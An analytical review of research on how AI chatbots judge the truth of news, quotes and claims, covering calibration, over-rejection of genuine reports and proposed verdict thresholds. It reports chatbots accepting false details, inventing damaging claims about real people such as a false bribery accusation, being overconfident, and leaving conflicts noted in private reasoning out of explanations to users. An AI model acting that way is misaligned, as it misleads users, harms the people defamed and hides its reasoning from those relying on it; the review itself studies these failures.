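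The method did worse on other questions. On those that Wu and colleagues built, where 89% of the documents were altered, it lost to a method that ignored the documents and often declined to answer, when both used the Llama model. On questions about housing law, where the models were wrong 60% of the time without help, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reading. News from after the model's training cutoff poses the same difficulty, because the model has little knowledge of its own to weigh against the text. It has to rely mainly on the source and on how often such reports are true.

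### Mostly true news and mostly false rumours

None of the models in the experiments so far could search the web. Two tests of commercial chatbots come closer to ordinary use, one involving mostly false texts and the other mostly true ones.

In the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues, with search switched on, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90% to 96% of questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. The multiple-choice format inflated these scores. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

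AI judges then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In more than 70% of them, the chatbot had found no useful source or had found one with different details. In only 123, or 8%, the chatbot had rejected the evidence it retrieved because of its own reasoning or beliefs. That is about 1% of all answers, so chatbots rarely rejected real news once they had found it. The share was higher for Gemini 3 Pro, at 21% of its errors. The rate could also be higher for startling events such as the capture of a president, because ordinary news seldom contradicts a model's memory as sharply.

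The same chatbots did far worse when the question contained a false detail. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53% but attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that found the number without checking its source would answer 53% and confirm the false attribution.

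On this test, the accuracy of four chatbots ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, even though it could search. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, because it often failed to find the right answer afterwards. A question about why the senator called for new reactors contains the same kind of false detail if the senator never called for them.

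Full Fact asked chatbots about claims it was checking, most of which were false. When it asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about Khan's policies. Its links led to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. Another Gemini answer claimed that the commentator Katie Hopkins had "unleashed hell" in the House of Commons by confronting Muslim MPs.

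Both claims would be easy to doubt, because British monarchs avoid public disputes with elected politicians, and Hopkins is not an MP, so she could not have spoken in a Commons debate. The chatbots apparently gave these objections less weight than the pages they had found or remembered.

Full Fact used the companies' programming interfaces and does not say whether it turned search on, though some answers cited web pages. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them.

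Only about four of the 39 errors on Full Fact's list are mainly denials of something true. In one, Grok said the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales, when it had. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a market fire AI-generated, and repeated the mistake after Full Fact published a correction. The imbalance is only weak evidence that chatbots lean towards accepting claims, because most of the claims tested were false and there were few true ones to reject. The BBC test has the opposite weakness, since its searches would have returned few false reports to accept.

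### Following a text without believing it

A model that repeats a text's claim may still treat it as somebody else's. Safety researchers sometimes want to test how a model behaves when it is mistaken about its situation, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied the difference between repeating a claim and believing it in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They put false facts into the standing instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model without search. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

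They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not name its instructions as the source. The original model met this standard 9% of the time on simple questions. When it went along with a false fact, it nearly always said where the fact had come from. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also surfaced in its internal activity more often than when it had been given no fact.

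The researchers then trained the model on documents that treated thousands of other invented facts as true. After 10,000 facts, the rate of belief in new ones rose to 86%. The internal signs of falsehood also largely disappeared in a model trained on about a thousand. Facts dated after the model's cutoff were harder to implant, because the trained model still tended to attribute them to its instructions.

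An assistant that has one report of the senator's speech should do as the original model does and attribute the claim to the report when discussing it. The experiment suggests that this behavior depends on training, so a company that rewarded smooth answers without sources might weaken it by accident.

Other models already leave such conflicts out of their answers. Lai and Huang took 31 questions about later events that o4-mini could answer without help but got wrong under Verify. When they asked it to explain its background knowledge before answering, it still adopted the false answer 27 times, without mentioning its earlier answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that Gemini and two open models often noted a conflict in their private reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. GPT-5.4 disclosed conflicts most often. The models disclosed the fewest conflicts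 on psychology questions, where false passages also misled them most.

A user's wording can also change how readily a model goes along with a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 small open models false statements phrased in 19 ways. Appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive, while phrases such as "My brother believes" were among the least. It is reasonable to give a brother's belief little weight, but a command adds no evidence. Larger models, and those trained as assistants, were less swayed by the false statements.

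### When the question is whether a text is fake

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether current models lean towards doubt or belief. It tested four recent models on two tasks using the same articles. In one task, the models read genuine and invented news passages from after their training cutoffs, one at a time, and said whether each was fabricated. They could not search for confirmation.

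| Model | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine news called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The models' verdict of "fabricated" is only about 2.1 times as likely for a fake article as for a genuine one (98% versus 46%). If 5% of the articles an assistant reads are fake, then out of 1,000 articles the models would correctly flag 49 of the 50 fakes and wrongly flag about 434 of the 950 genuine ones. Roughly nine in ten flagged articles would be genuine.

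Models expressed far less doubt when they had to use an invented article to make a forecast. In their written reasoning, they questioned whether the event was real in only 4% to 6% of cases, and most of the forecasts relied on that event.

When current models misjudge a text they have been given, they therefore mostly believe it too readily if asked to use it, and doubt it too much if asked whether it is fake. The first error is probably more common overall, because most requests ask a model to use a text. But someone who has seen a startling quote is likely to ask whether it is real, and a model that would have summarised the senator's speech without questioning it may then call the same report a fabrication.

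The models had some ability to spot the inventions. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. Style may explain part of this success, since a model had written all the invented articles. But the models had also been told how many fakes to expect, and without that information they flagged nearly half of the genuine news.

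## How well calibrated are AI verdicts, and do they reject too many true claims?

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well calibrated AI verdicts are or whether they reject too many true claims, because it depends on how many of the tested claims are true. Zhang and Stadie's four models flagged 98% of invented articles and 46% of genuine ones. At those rates, they would be right about 94% of the time if 90% of the articles were invented, but only about 58% of the time if 90% were genuine.

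### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose that two assistants each judge the same 1,000 claims about public figures, of which 900 are false. The counts are invented:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected, out of 900 | 891 | 819 |
| True claims accepted, out of 100 | 19 | 91 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| True claims rejected | 81% | 9% |

Assistants A and B are equally accurate, but A rejects nine times as many true claims. A is barely more accurate than a program that rejects everything, which would be right 90% of the time because 90% of the claims are false. If half of the claims were true, B would still be right 91% of the time, but A's accuracy would fall to 59%.

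*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a real model much like A. It rejected 96.2% of falsified definitions, more than any other model tested, but also 83.7% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be about 88% on a test with nine false definitions for every correct one, and about 56% on a test with equal numbers of each.

Accuracy also ignores how confident an assistant was. The Brier score takes this into account. If p is the probability that the assistant gives to a claim, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, then:

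Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose A and B both assign a 95% probability to the claims they accept and 5% to those they reject. Each correct verdict then adds 0.0025 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.9025.

| Claims scored | Brier score of A | Brier score of B |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
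| Only the true ones | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| A set in which half are true | 0.37 | 0.08 |

Like accuracy, the Brier score doesn't show the problem on the original claims. It shows the problem when the true claims are scored separately or when the set contains enough of them. On the balanced set, A's Brier score is worse than if it had said 50% every time.

A calibration curve groups claims by the probability the assistant gave them and plots the share of each group that proved true. On the balanced set, 45% of the claims that A gave a 5% chance are true, compared with 9% for B. But 95% of the claims that A gave a 95% chance are true, so A is reliable only when it accepts a claim. On the original set, only 8% of the claims that A rejected are true, which looks close to the 5% it gave them.

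Good calibration isn't enough by itself. An assistant that gave each of the original claims a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help users decide which claims to believe. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also measures whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones.

### About half of the posts people doubt may be true

A realistic test should contain true and false claims in roughly the proportions that users ask about. The best evidence on that mix comes from X, where users can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 of these requests from January and February 2026, a 10% random sample of those containing phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts they analysed, and judged 51.4% of those true.

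These are Grok's own verdicts, so if Grok rejects too many true claims, the real share of true claims is higher. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of 600 requests. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. With Perplexity's judgements as the reference, the true share was 50.2%. Two models can make the same mistakes, but they would have to be wrong very often for the real share to be as low as one in ten.

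Only 4.6% of the answered requests were about whether somebody had really said something, but that is still about 1,400 requests in the sample, which suggests some 14,000 on X over the two months. The 51.4% covers claims of every kind, and the share of doubted quotes that were real could be quite different.

Professional fact-checkers publish a very different mix of verdicts. Wack and Warren cite a count of articles from two American fact-checkers, in which 11% of PolitiFact's and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim true or mostly true. In their own analysis of 39 organisations, 8% of claims were rated true, and the share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. The most likely reason is that fact-checkers choose claims that seem to need correcting, whereas Grok answers whatever users ask. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, rated 74% of its claims true.

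Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, also does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes about the posts in the sample, and none appeared. Someone who doubts a true post may therefore find plenty of corrections of similar claims but no confirmation of that post.

A model that learned from published fact-checks could acquire a bad prior. Suppose it learns that 11% of disputed claims are true, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false:

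11/89 × 4 = 44/89, which is a probability of about 33%

With the mix that Wack and Warren found, the same evidence gives:

51.4/48.6 × 4 ≈ 4.2, which is a probability of about 81%

The model would rate the claim as probably false when it is probably true. This is an inference, because none of the studies described here trains a model on fact-checks and measures how its prior changes.

Some evidence suggests that training can change whom a model doubts. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave models PolitiFact claims under the names of invented social media users with different jobs, and compared each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. One openly published training recipe made models more likely to call a claim false when the user had a lower-status job, by less than one percentage point. The recipes of Meta, Alibaba and Mistral did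 not, and none of the seven commercial models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google showed the bias. Doubting some users more than others is different from doubting claims in general, so this result only makes the inference more plausible.

### How often does Grok agree with fact-checkers?

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the research, cited by Wack and Warren, used 188 posts and found a smaller gap, with Grok agreeing with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreeing with one another 59.3% of the time.

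This is a respectable result for Grok, but it also shows how often professionals disagree. Part of any model's apparent error rate comes from posts on which experts themselves disagree. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a bot's errors come more from rejecting true posts or from accepting false ones.

### Real celebrity news that models called fake

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that some models reject one kind of true story more than another. Lai gave four models real articles from GossipCop, a collection of real and fake news mostly about entertainment. Of the articles used, 1,421 were celebrity stories and 379 were hard news, such as reports on court cases. The models saw only the text and had to classify each article as real or fake.

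| Model | Real celebrity news called fake | Real hard news called fake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The results for Claude and Gemini show that a model doesn't have to reject real celebrity news more often than other real news. But this comparison used only real articles, so a model that called everything real would have had a perfect score. The two models' low rates of rejecting real articles are therefore not evidence that either can recognise a fake.

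Many of the stories were also old. Lai's examples include preparations for Prince Harry's 2018 wedding to Meghan Markle, so some of the events may have been in the models' training data. The much higher rates that Zhang and Stadie found for genuine news from after the cutoff are probably a better guide to how models treat surprising new reports.

Gossipy writing doesn't seem to be the main cause. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the celebrity stories in the style of hard news and gave both versions to the models. DeepSeek called five of the 50 fake both before and after the rewriting, correcting three of its mistakes but making three new ones. GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 after. The rewriting also shortened the articles by about 40%, and the loss of detail may have made some of them less convincing.

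Lai then read the reasons that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave in 85 cases where they had wrongly called a celebrity story fake:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody could verify a claim about private life | 29 |
| Entertainment journalism is unreliable | 21 |
| Both | 6 |
| Something else, or unclear | 29 |

One person sorted the cases, and a model's stated reason may not be what led to its verdict. Still, in the most common stated reason, the model treats a claim it can't confirm as false. Models could make the same mistake with many out-of-character claims, because they concern a marriage, an illness or a sudden retirement that no public record would show at first.

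When Lai told DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, it corrected 77 of 155 false rejections. It did not accept more fake articles as a result, catching 54% with the instruction and 51% without it. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the fact-checker instruction corrected only 3 of 33 false rejections and produced 7 new ones. DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai repeated the original instruction on 249 articles that DeepSeek had called fake, the model changed its answer on 94.

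### Fifteen models and 6,137 political claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, led from Stanford University, for *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from True to Pants on Fire, or answer that it lacked enough information.

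They scored the models by F1, which is high only if most claims that receive a label deserve it and most claims that deserve the label receive it. They averaged this over the six labels, and a perfect score is 1. The results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, show the general pattern:

| What the model could use | F1 | Claims given the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.26 | 27% |
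| Web search | 0.76 | 77% |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles | 0.90 | 86% |
| Web search and the summaries | 0.92 | 92% |

PolitiFact had rated 31% of these claims False, so a program that always answered "False" would have been right more often than GPT-4o was from memory. But the test is harsh because it uses six labels, and calling a Half True claim Mostly False counts as entirely wrong. Models that reasoned before answering did only slightly better.

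The improvement from search and summaries shows that a model can use an existing fact-check, but not that it can judge a claim nobody has checked, such as a quote that appeared an hour ago. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and nearly half of the answers from GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim being checked. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also cautions that models could do worse on breaking news.

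The weakest model, Meta's very small Llama 3.2 3B, is an extreme case of false rejection. Working from memory, it correctly labelled almost none of the 639 True claims and labelled roughly 70% of all the claims Mostly False. GPT-4o with search and summaries correctly labelled 95% of the True claims.

The models were also poor at identifying when they lacked evidence. Most chose "not enough information" for fewer than 10% of claims, and their choice of it corresponded poorly to whether the relevant article was among the summaries they received. An assistant with this habit will give a verdict when it should say it can't tell.

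About 25% of the claims in this sample were True or Mostly True, well above the 11% that Wack and Warren cite for PolitiFact. The two counts may cover different years, and true ratings have become rarer. At either rate, false claims are so common that a model could reject many true claims and still have high overall accuracy.

### Is it harder to confirm a truth than to refute a falsehood?

It often is, because a single contradiction can refute a claim, whereas confirming it requires evidence for every part. An early version of ChatGPT shows the difference. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked it about 20 true and 20 false political headlines:

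| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

Other researchers found the opposite. In Yao, Sun and Xue's *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM did better on true claims than on false ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT correctly judged 72% of 12,784 fact-checked statements and was also more accurate on the true ones.

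The difference probably depends on whether the truth was in the model's training data. The claims in Yao and colleagues' test came from invented news stories, but the true ones included lasting facts, such as Massachusetts bordering New Hampshire. A model can confirm those from memory. ChatGPT couldn't do this with recent headlines, and it often replied that an event was possible but that it had no information about it. A real reversal after the training cutoff is like those headlines, so it will be much harder for a model without search to confirm than an old fact.

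When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 search results, it left fewer claims undecided but made more mistakes. It tended to give a verdict even when the search returned nothing.

Researchers also need to count the claims a model declines to judge. In the test by Saju and colleagues, which covered 61,514 claims in 30 languages, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of five models, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. The 73% must refer to the claims it classified, so it correctly classified only about 42% of the total. Declining may have been the right choice for many of the remaining claims it didn't classify, but an accuracy figure that excludes them can't show whether it was.

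### What a wrong "false" does to readers

The headline experiment also measured how ChatGPT's verdicts affected people's beliefs. The researchers asked some of the 2,159 American participants whether they believed each headline. Among people who had to read ChatGPT's verdicts, belief in the true headlines it had called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than among people who saw no verdicts. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT said it was unsure.

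Overall, ChatGPT's verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, even though it had caught 90% of the false ones. Fact-checks by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly because more people believed the true ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT did worst.

The model is old and it wrongly rejected only four headlines, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants. But the experiment tested the harm directly, and the harm does not depend on how the mistake arose. If an assistant wrongly tells people that the senator never called for new reactors, some will probably stop believing a true report.

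### Do current models know how sure to be?

An assistant can give a probability instead of a verdict, but this helps only if the probability is reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the chance that each answer was right. Its Brier score compares that stated chance with whether the answer was correct. With four options, someone who guessed every time and said 25% would score about 0.19.

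Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, despite getting only 70.5% of the answers right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The volunteer must have been better at judging which answers were doubtful.

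Newer models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident in a version with buried evidence.

The gap was far larger in a test on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It predicted an average success rate of 62% and achieved 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.35, whereas predicting 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

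Part of that gap probably comes from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain errors, the problems it picks will include many whose chances it overestimated. An assistant that searches the web only when its confidence is low runs the same risk with the questions it answers from memory.

None of these three tests included questions about surprising news. They also combined all of a model's answers. If a model is too confident when its verdict is "false" and too hesitant when its verdict is "true", the two errors could cancel out in the average. Researchers should therefore draw a separate calibration curve for each verdict.

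### A test of out-of-character claims

None of the studies described here tests whether models unfairly reject true claims for being out of character. Lai compared kinds of news, and FutureBench compared true and false accounts but did not sort them by how well they fit a person's record. DeVerna and colleagues removed 298 Flip-O-Meter ratings from their PolitiFact data because those ratings do not measure whether a claim is true.

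A suitable test would use four groups of claims, all dated after the model's cutoff:

| | Fits the person's record | Clashes with the record |
|---|---|---|
| True | A real statement of a known position | A real reversal |
| False | An invented statement of a known position | An invented reversal |

Trump's February 2026 call for Iranians to take over their government could go in the top right group for a model with an earlier cutoff. Where possible, each person should appear in all four groups, so that a model's bias for or against a particular politician does not affect the comparison. People who have seen only the record up to the cutoff should judge which claims clash with that record.

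The true and false reports also need to look alike. One writer should give them all the same style and length, and the researchers should attribute them to the same mix of sources. The researchers should also keep the invented quotes private, since a leaked one could circulate as real.

The model would give each report a probability and a verdict, which could be "can't tell". The researchers should run the test once without web search and once with it, because a model that first rates a report as unlikely may accept it after finding the original speech. The version with search would need false claims that are already circulating, since a search for a newly invented quote would find nothing.

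Reversals should have a lower prior, so a lower probability for real reversals would not prove that the model was unfair. Researchers could remove the difference in priors by telling the model that half of the reports in each column are true. Its average probability in each column should then be close to 50%.

These invented results would show an unfair penalty:

| | Average probability for true reports | Average probability for false reports | Average for all | Share that are true |
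|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the record | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Clashes with the record | 55% | 5% | 30% | 50% |

The model separates true reports from false ones equally well in both rows, by 50 points. But it takes 20 points off every report that clashes with the record, despite having the information that half of them are true. If the second row were 60% and 40%, the model would be worse at telling real reversals from invented ones but not biased against reports of reversals.

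The researchers should also run the test without stating the mix of true and false claims, because users rarely supply one. That version would show the model's prior for surprising reports, which they could compare with the share of such reports that turn out to be true in practice.

The hardest part would be finding enough real reversals. With 150 reports in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two acceptance rates near 50% would be about 11 points, so the study could detect a 20-point penalty but not a 5-point one. If about 2% of positions reverse in a year, as in the earlier illustration, researchers would need to follow about 5,000 positions to find 150 reversals within 18 months. They would have to start again for each model with a later cutoff.

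## What should an assistant say about a claim it finds hard to believe?

After an assistant estimates how probable a claim is, it still has to decide what to tell the user. It could doubt any claim that doesn't fit the person's record, accept the text it was given, withhold judgement until it finds confirmation, or give a probability with reasons.

Three examples from earlier sections show how these policies differ. In each, a user pastes a short text without a link and asks whether it is true. The model can't search, and its training data end in December 2025.

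- **A real reversal after the cutoff.** On 28 February 2026, Donald Trump called on Iranians to take over their government.
- **A fabricated confession.** Mark Zuckerberg says that he controls billions of people's confidential data and thus owns their future. The clip is a deepfake.
- **An obscure genuine quote.** Decades ago, Joe Biden said that President Roosevelt "clearly had the right" to send Congress a proposal to pack the Supreme Court.

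### Four policies and three claims

The best version of the policy of doubting claims that don't fit requires more evidence the worse the fit, and never calls a claim fabricated. It works well for the Zuckerberg clip, but it also rejects Trump's appeal, because ten years of statements contradict it and a text without a link is weak evidence. The result for Biden depends on which position the model recalls, and the early ChatGPT that the GDELT Project tested recalled both.

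An assistant that follows the text can attribute the claim with a phrase like "according to the text you pasted", which keeps the reply accurate even if the text is false. But the user already knows what the text says and wants to know whether to believe it. If the assistant treats the text as true, it is right about Trump and Biden and wrong about Zuckerberg. Its overall accuracy depends on how many of the texts it sees are true, as Pham and Tran proved for every fixed rule.

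Withholding judgement never produces a wrong verdict, and it works best when the assistant searches first and tells the user what would confirm the claim. But without search, the assistant gives all three users the same reply, even though it has good reason to think the confession is fake.

The remaining policy is to estimate a probability and explain it. These numbers are illustrative:

| Claim | Prior | Likelihood ratio of the pasted text | Probability |
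|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's appeal to Iranians | 1 in 20 | 30 | 61% |
| Zuckerberg's confession | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Biden on Roosevelt | 1 in 5 | 12 | 75% |

The prior probability of a reversal by Trump is fairly high because he had raised regime change himself in June 2025. The report of Zuckerberg's confession is weak evidence that he made it, because his critics had an obvious reason to invent it. The remark attributed to Biden is mild, and somebody who wanted to embarrass him would probably have made up something stronger.

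Withholding judgement and giving a probability lead to the same answer if the assistant can search and finds the original recording or transcript. They lead to different answers when a search doesn't settle whether the claim is true, as can happen in the first hour after an event or with a remark made at a county meeting.

### When is a flat verdict justified?

Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and giving no verdict scores 0. If a claim has probability *p*, calling it true earns on average:

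p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is more than 0 only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

The assistant should call a claim true if its probability, *p*, is above one half when *c* is 1, or above nine tenths when *c* is 9. Likewise, it should call a claim false if the probability that it is false, 1 − *p*, exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*). This means *p* must be below 1 / (1 + *c*), which is one tenth when *c* is 9.

The anti-nuclear senator's quote was 13% likely to be real when an anonymous page carried it and 97% likely when an established outlet did. When *c* is 9, the assistant can call the outlet's report true but should give no verdict on the anonymous page's.

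Here are the total scores of the four policies on the three claims. Doubting what doesn't fit counts as rejecting all three, and the last policy gives a verdict only when the probability passes the threshold:

| Policy | Total when c is 1 | Total when c is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt what doesn't fit | −1 | −17 |
| Follow the supplied text | 1 | −7 |
| Withhold unless confirmed | 0 | 0 |
| Give a probability with reasons | 3 | 1 |

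Three hand-picked claims can't prove that one policy is better, and the last one does well here partly because its probabilities are sensible. With an overconfident model it could do worse than silence. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right about 82% of the time in the calibration test mentioned earlier, had trusted its 98% confidence and answered every question flatly, its average score with *c* at 9 would have been:

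0.82 − 0.18 × 9 = −0.80

A reply without a verdict can also be worth more than 0. If the assistant explains what it knows and where to look, and that reply is worth *s* points, a flat verdict has to beat *s*:

p > (c + s) / (1 + c)

The better an assistant can explain its doubts, the less often it needs to give a verdict that leaves them out. When *s* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 75% if *c* is 1, and from 90% to 95% if *c* is 9.

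The assistant should calculate the probability of fabrication separately, because a claim can be false without anybody having invented it. Suppose a quote has a 5% chance of being real, and 60% of false quotes of this kind are inventions, while the rest are misquotations, satire or another speaker's words. The probability that somebody fabricated the quote is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. With *c* at 9, the assistant can say the quote is probably not real, and even call it false, but should not call it fabricated.

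### Damaging falsehoods about real people

The harm from a mistake depends on who suffers it. When a chatbot repeats a false accusation, the person accused is usually absent from the conversation and may never learn of it, and the same model may repeat the accusation to many other people.

Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, reported that ChatGPT had named Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, among those found guilty in a bribery case. The case involved Note Printing Australia, part of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged. He learned of ChatGPT's claim from his constituents, and his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the errors or face a lawsuit.

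The accusation was very out of character for Hood. ChatGPT probably associated his name with the bribery scandal but got his role wrong. A story about bribery has few roles, so an error about a whistleblower can easily turn them into a culprit. Checking the claim against Hood's record would have helped, provided that the model remembered the record correctly.

Courts disagree about who is responsible for such errors. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after radio host Mark Walters sued over false statements ChatGPT made about his part in a federal lawsuit. According to the research project Knowing Machines, OpenAI had pointed to its disclaimers and argued that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so never really factual assertions.

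A German court, by contrast, ruled against Google in June 2026 over false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The court attributed the summaries directly to Google, held that a warning to check them was not enough to protect the company, and temporarily barred it from repeating the claims, ASIS International reports. The judges reasoned that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if people had to verify every source and statement, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. Google said it would appeal.

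Two American cases against Google remain open. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's Bard chatbot spread false sexual assault accusations against him and produced arguments for his execution. Claims Journal (2026) quotes the judge calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". The court has not decided whether Google is liable. In the other case, the company LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million over a statement that it says Google's tool made up and that the cited sources did not support. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that customers cancelled contracts after the statement appeared. Another firm, Benesch, says that the early American suits have mostly struggled.

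Disclaimers are a poor way to express doubt, whatever the courts decide about them. Users need to know which answers are doubtful, and a warning that a company prints under every answer doesn't help them tell, because it is as likely to appear under a true answer as under a false one (a likelihood ratio of 1).

A specific probability can also do harm. If an assistant writes that there is a 20% chance that a named mayor took bribes, many readers will remember the bribes and forget the number. For an accusation of crime or abuse, it would be better to describe the evidence without a figure. The assistant could say, for example, that it has found no charge, court record or report from a named source.

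### True events that somebody calls fake

The opposite mistake is to deny an event that happened. The Tow Center wrote in CJR that confident denials like those of Nicolás Maduro's capture "risk persuading users that they have been manipulated". Someone who believes that may then distrust the outlets that reported it correctly.

Politicians can also sometimes escape blame by dismissing true reports as fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals and then read responses the politicians might have given. Claiming the story was misinformation raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but was largely ineffective against video.

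Most claims that users paste into an assistant are text, which is the form of evidence the tactic worked against. If the assistant calls a true report fabricated, it seems to independently support the politician's denial. The experiments did not include an AI assistant, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The liar's dividend also affects how much weight a denial deserves. Suppose that politicians deny 95% of the false quotes that reporters ask them about, and 60% of the true but embarrassing ones. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, which would lower the probability of a claim from 50% to only 39%. If the politician is asked and doesn't deny the quote, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, which would raise the probability from 50% to 89%. An assistant should report a denial but shouldn't treat it as proof that the quote is fake.

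### Different costs for different claims

An assistant can use one cost for wrongly calling a claim true and another for wrongly calling it false. The costs below are illustrative judgements:

| Claim | Cost of wrongly saying "true" | Say "true" above | Cost of wrongly saying "false" | Say "false" below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A singer likes a rival's album | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| The senator now supports reactors | 4 | 80% | 4 | 20% |
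| A mayor went to prison for bribery | 49 | 98% | 4 | 20% |
| Foreign troops have captured a president | 4 | 80% | 19 | 5% |

A mayor could lose an election or a career over a false accusation, so an assistant needs very strong evidence before repeating the accusation. If troops really have captured a president, users may need to change their travel plans or contact relatives, and an assistant could put them in danger by denying that it happened.

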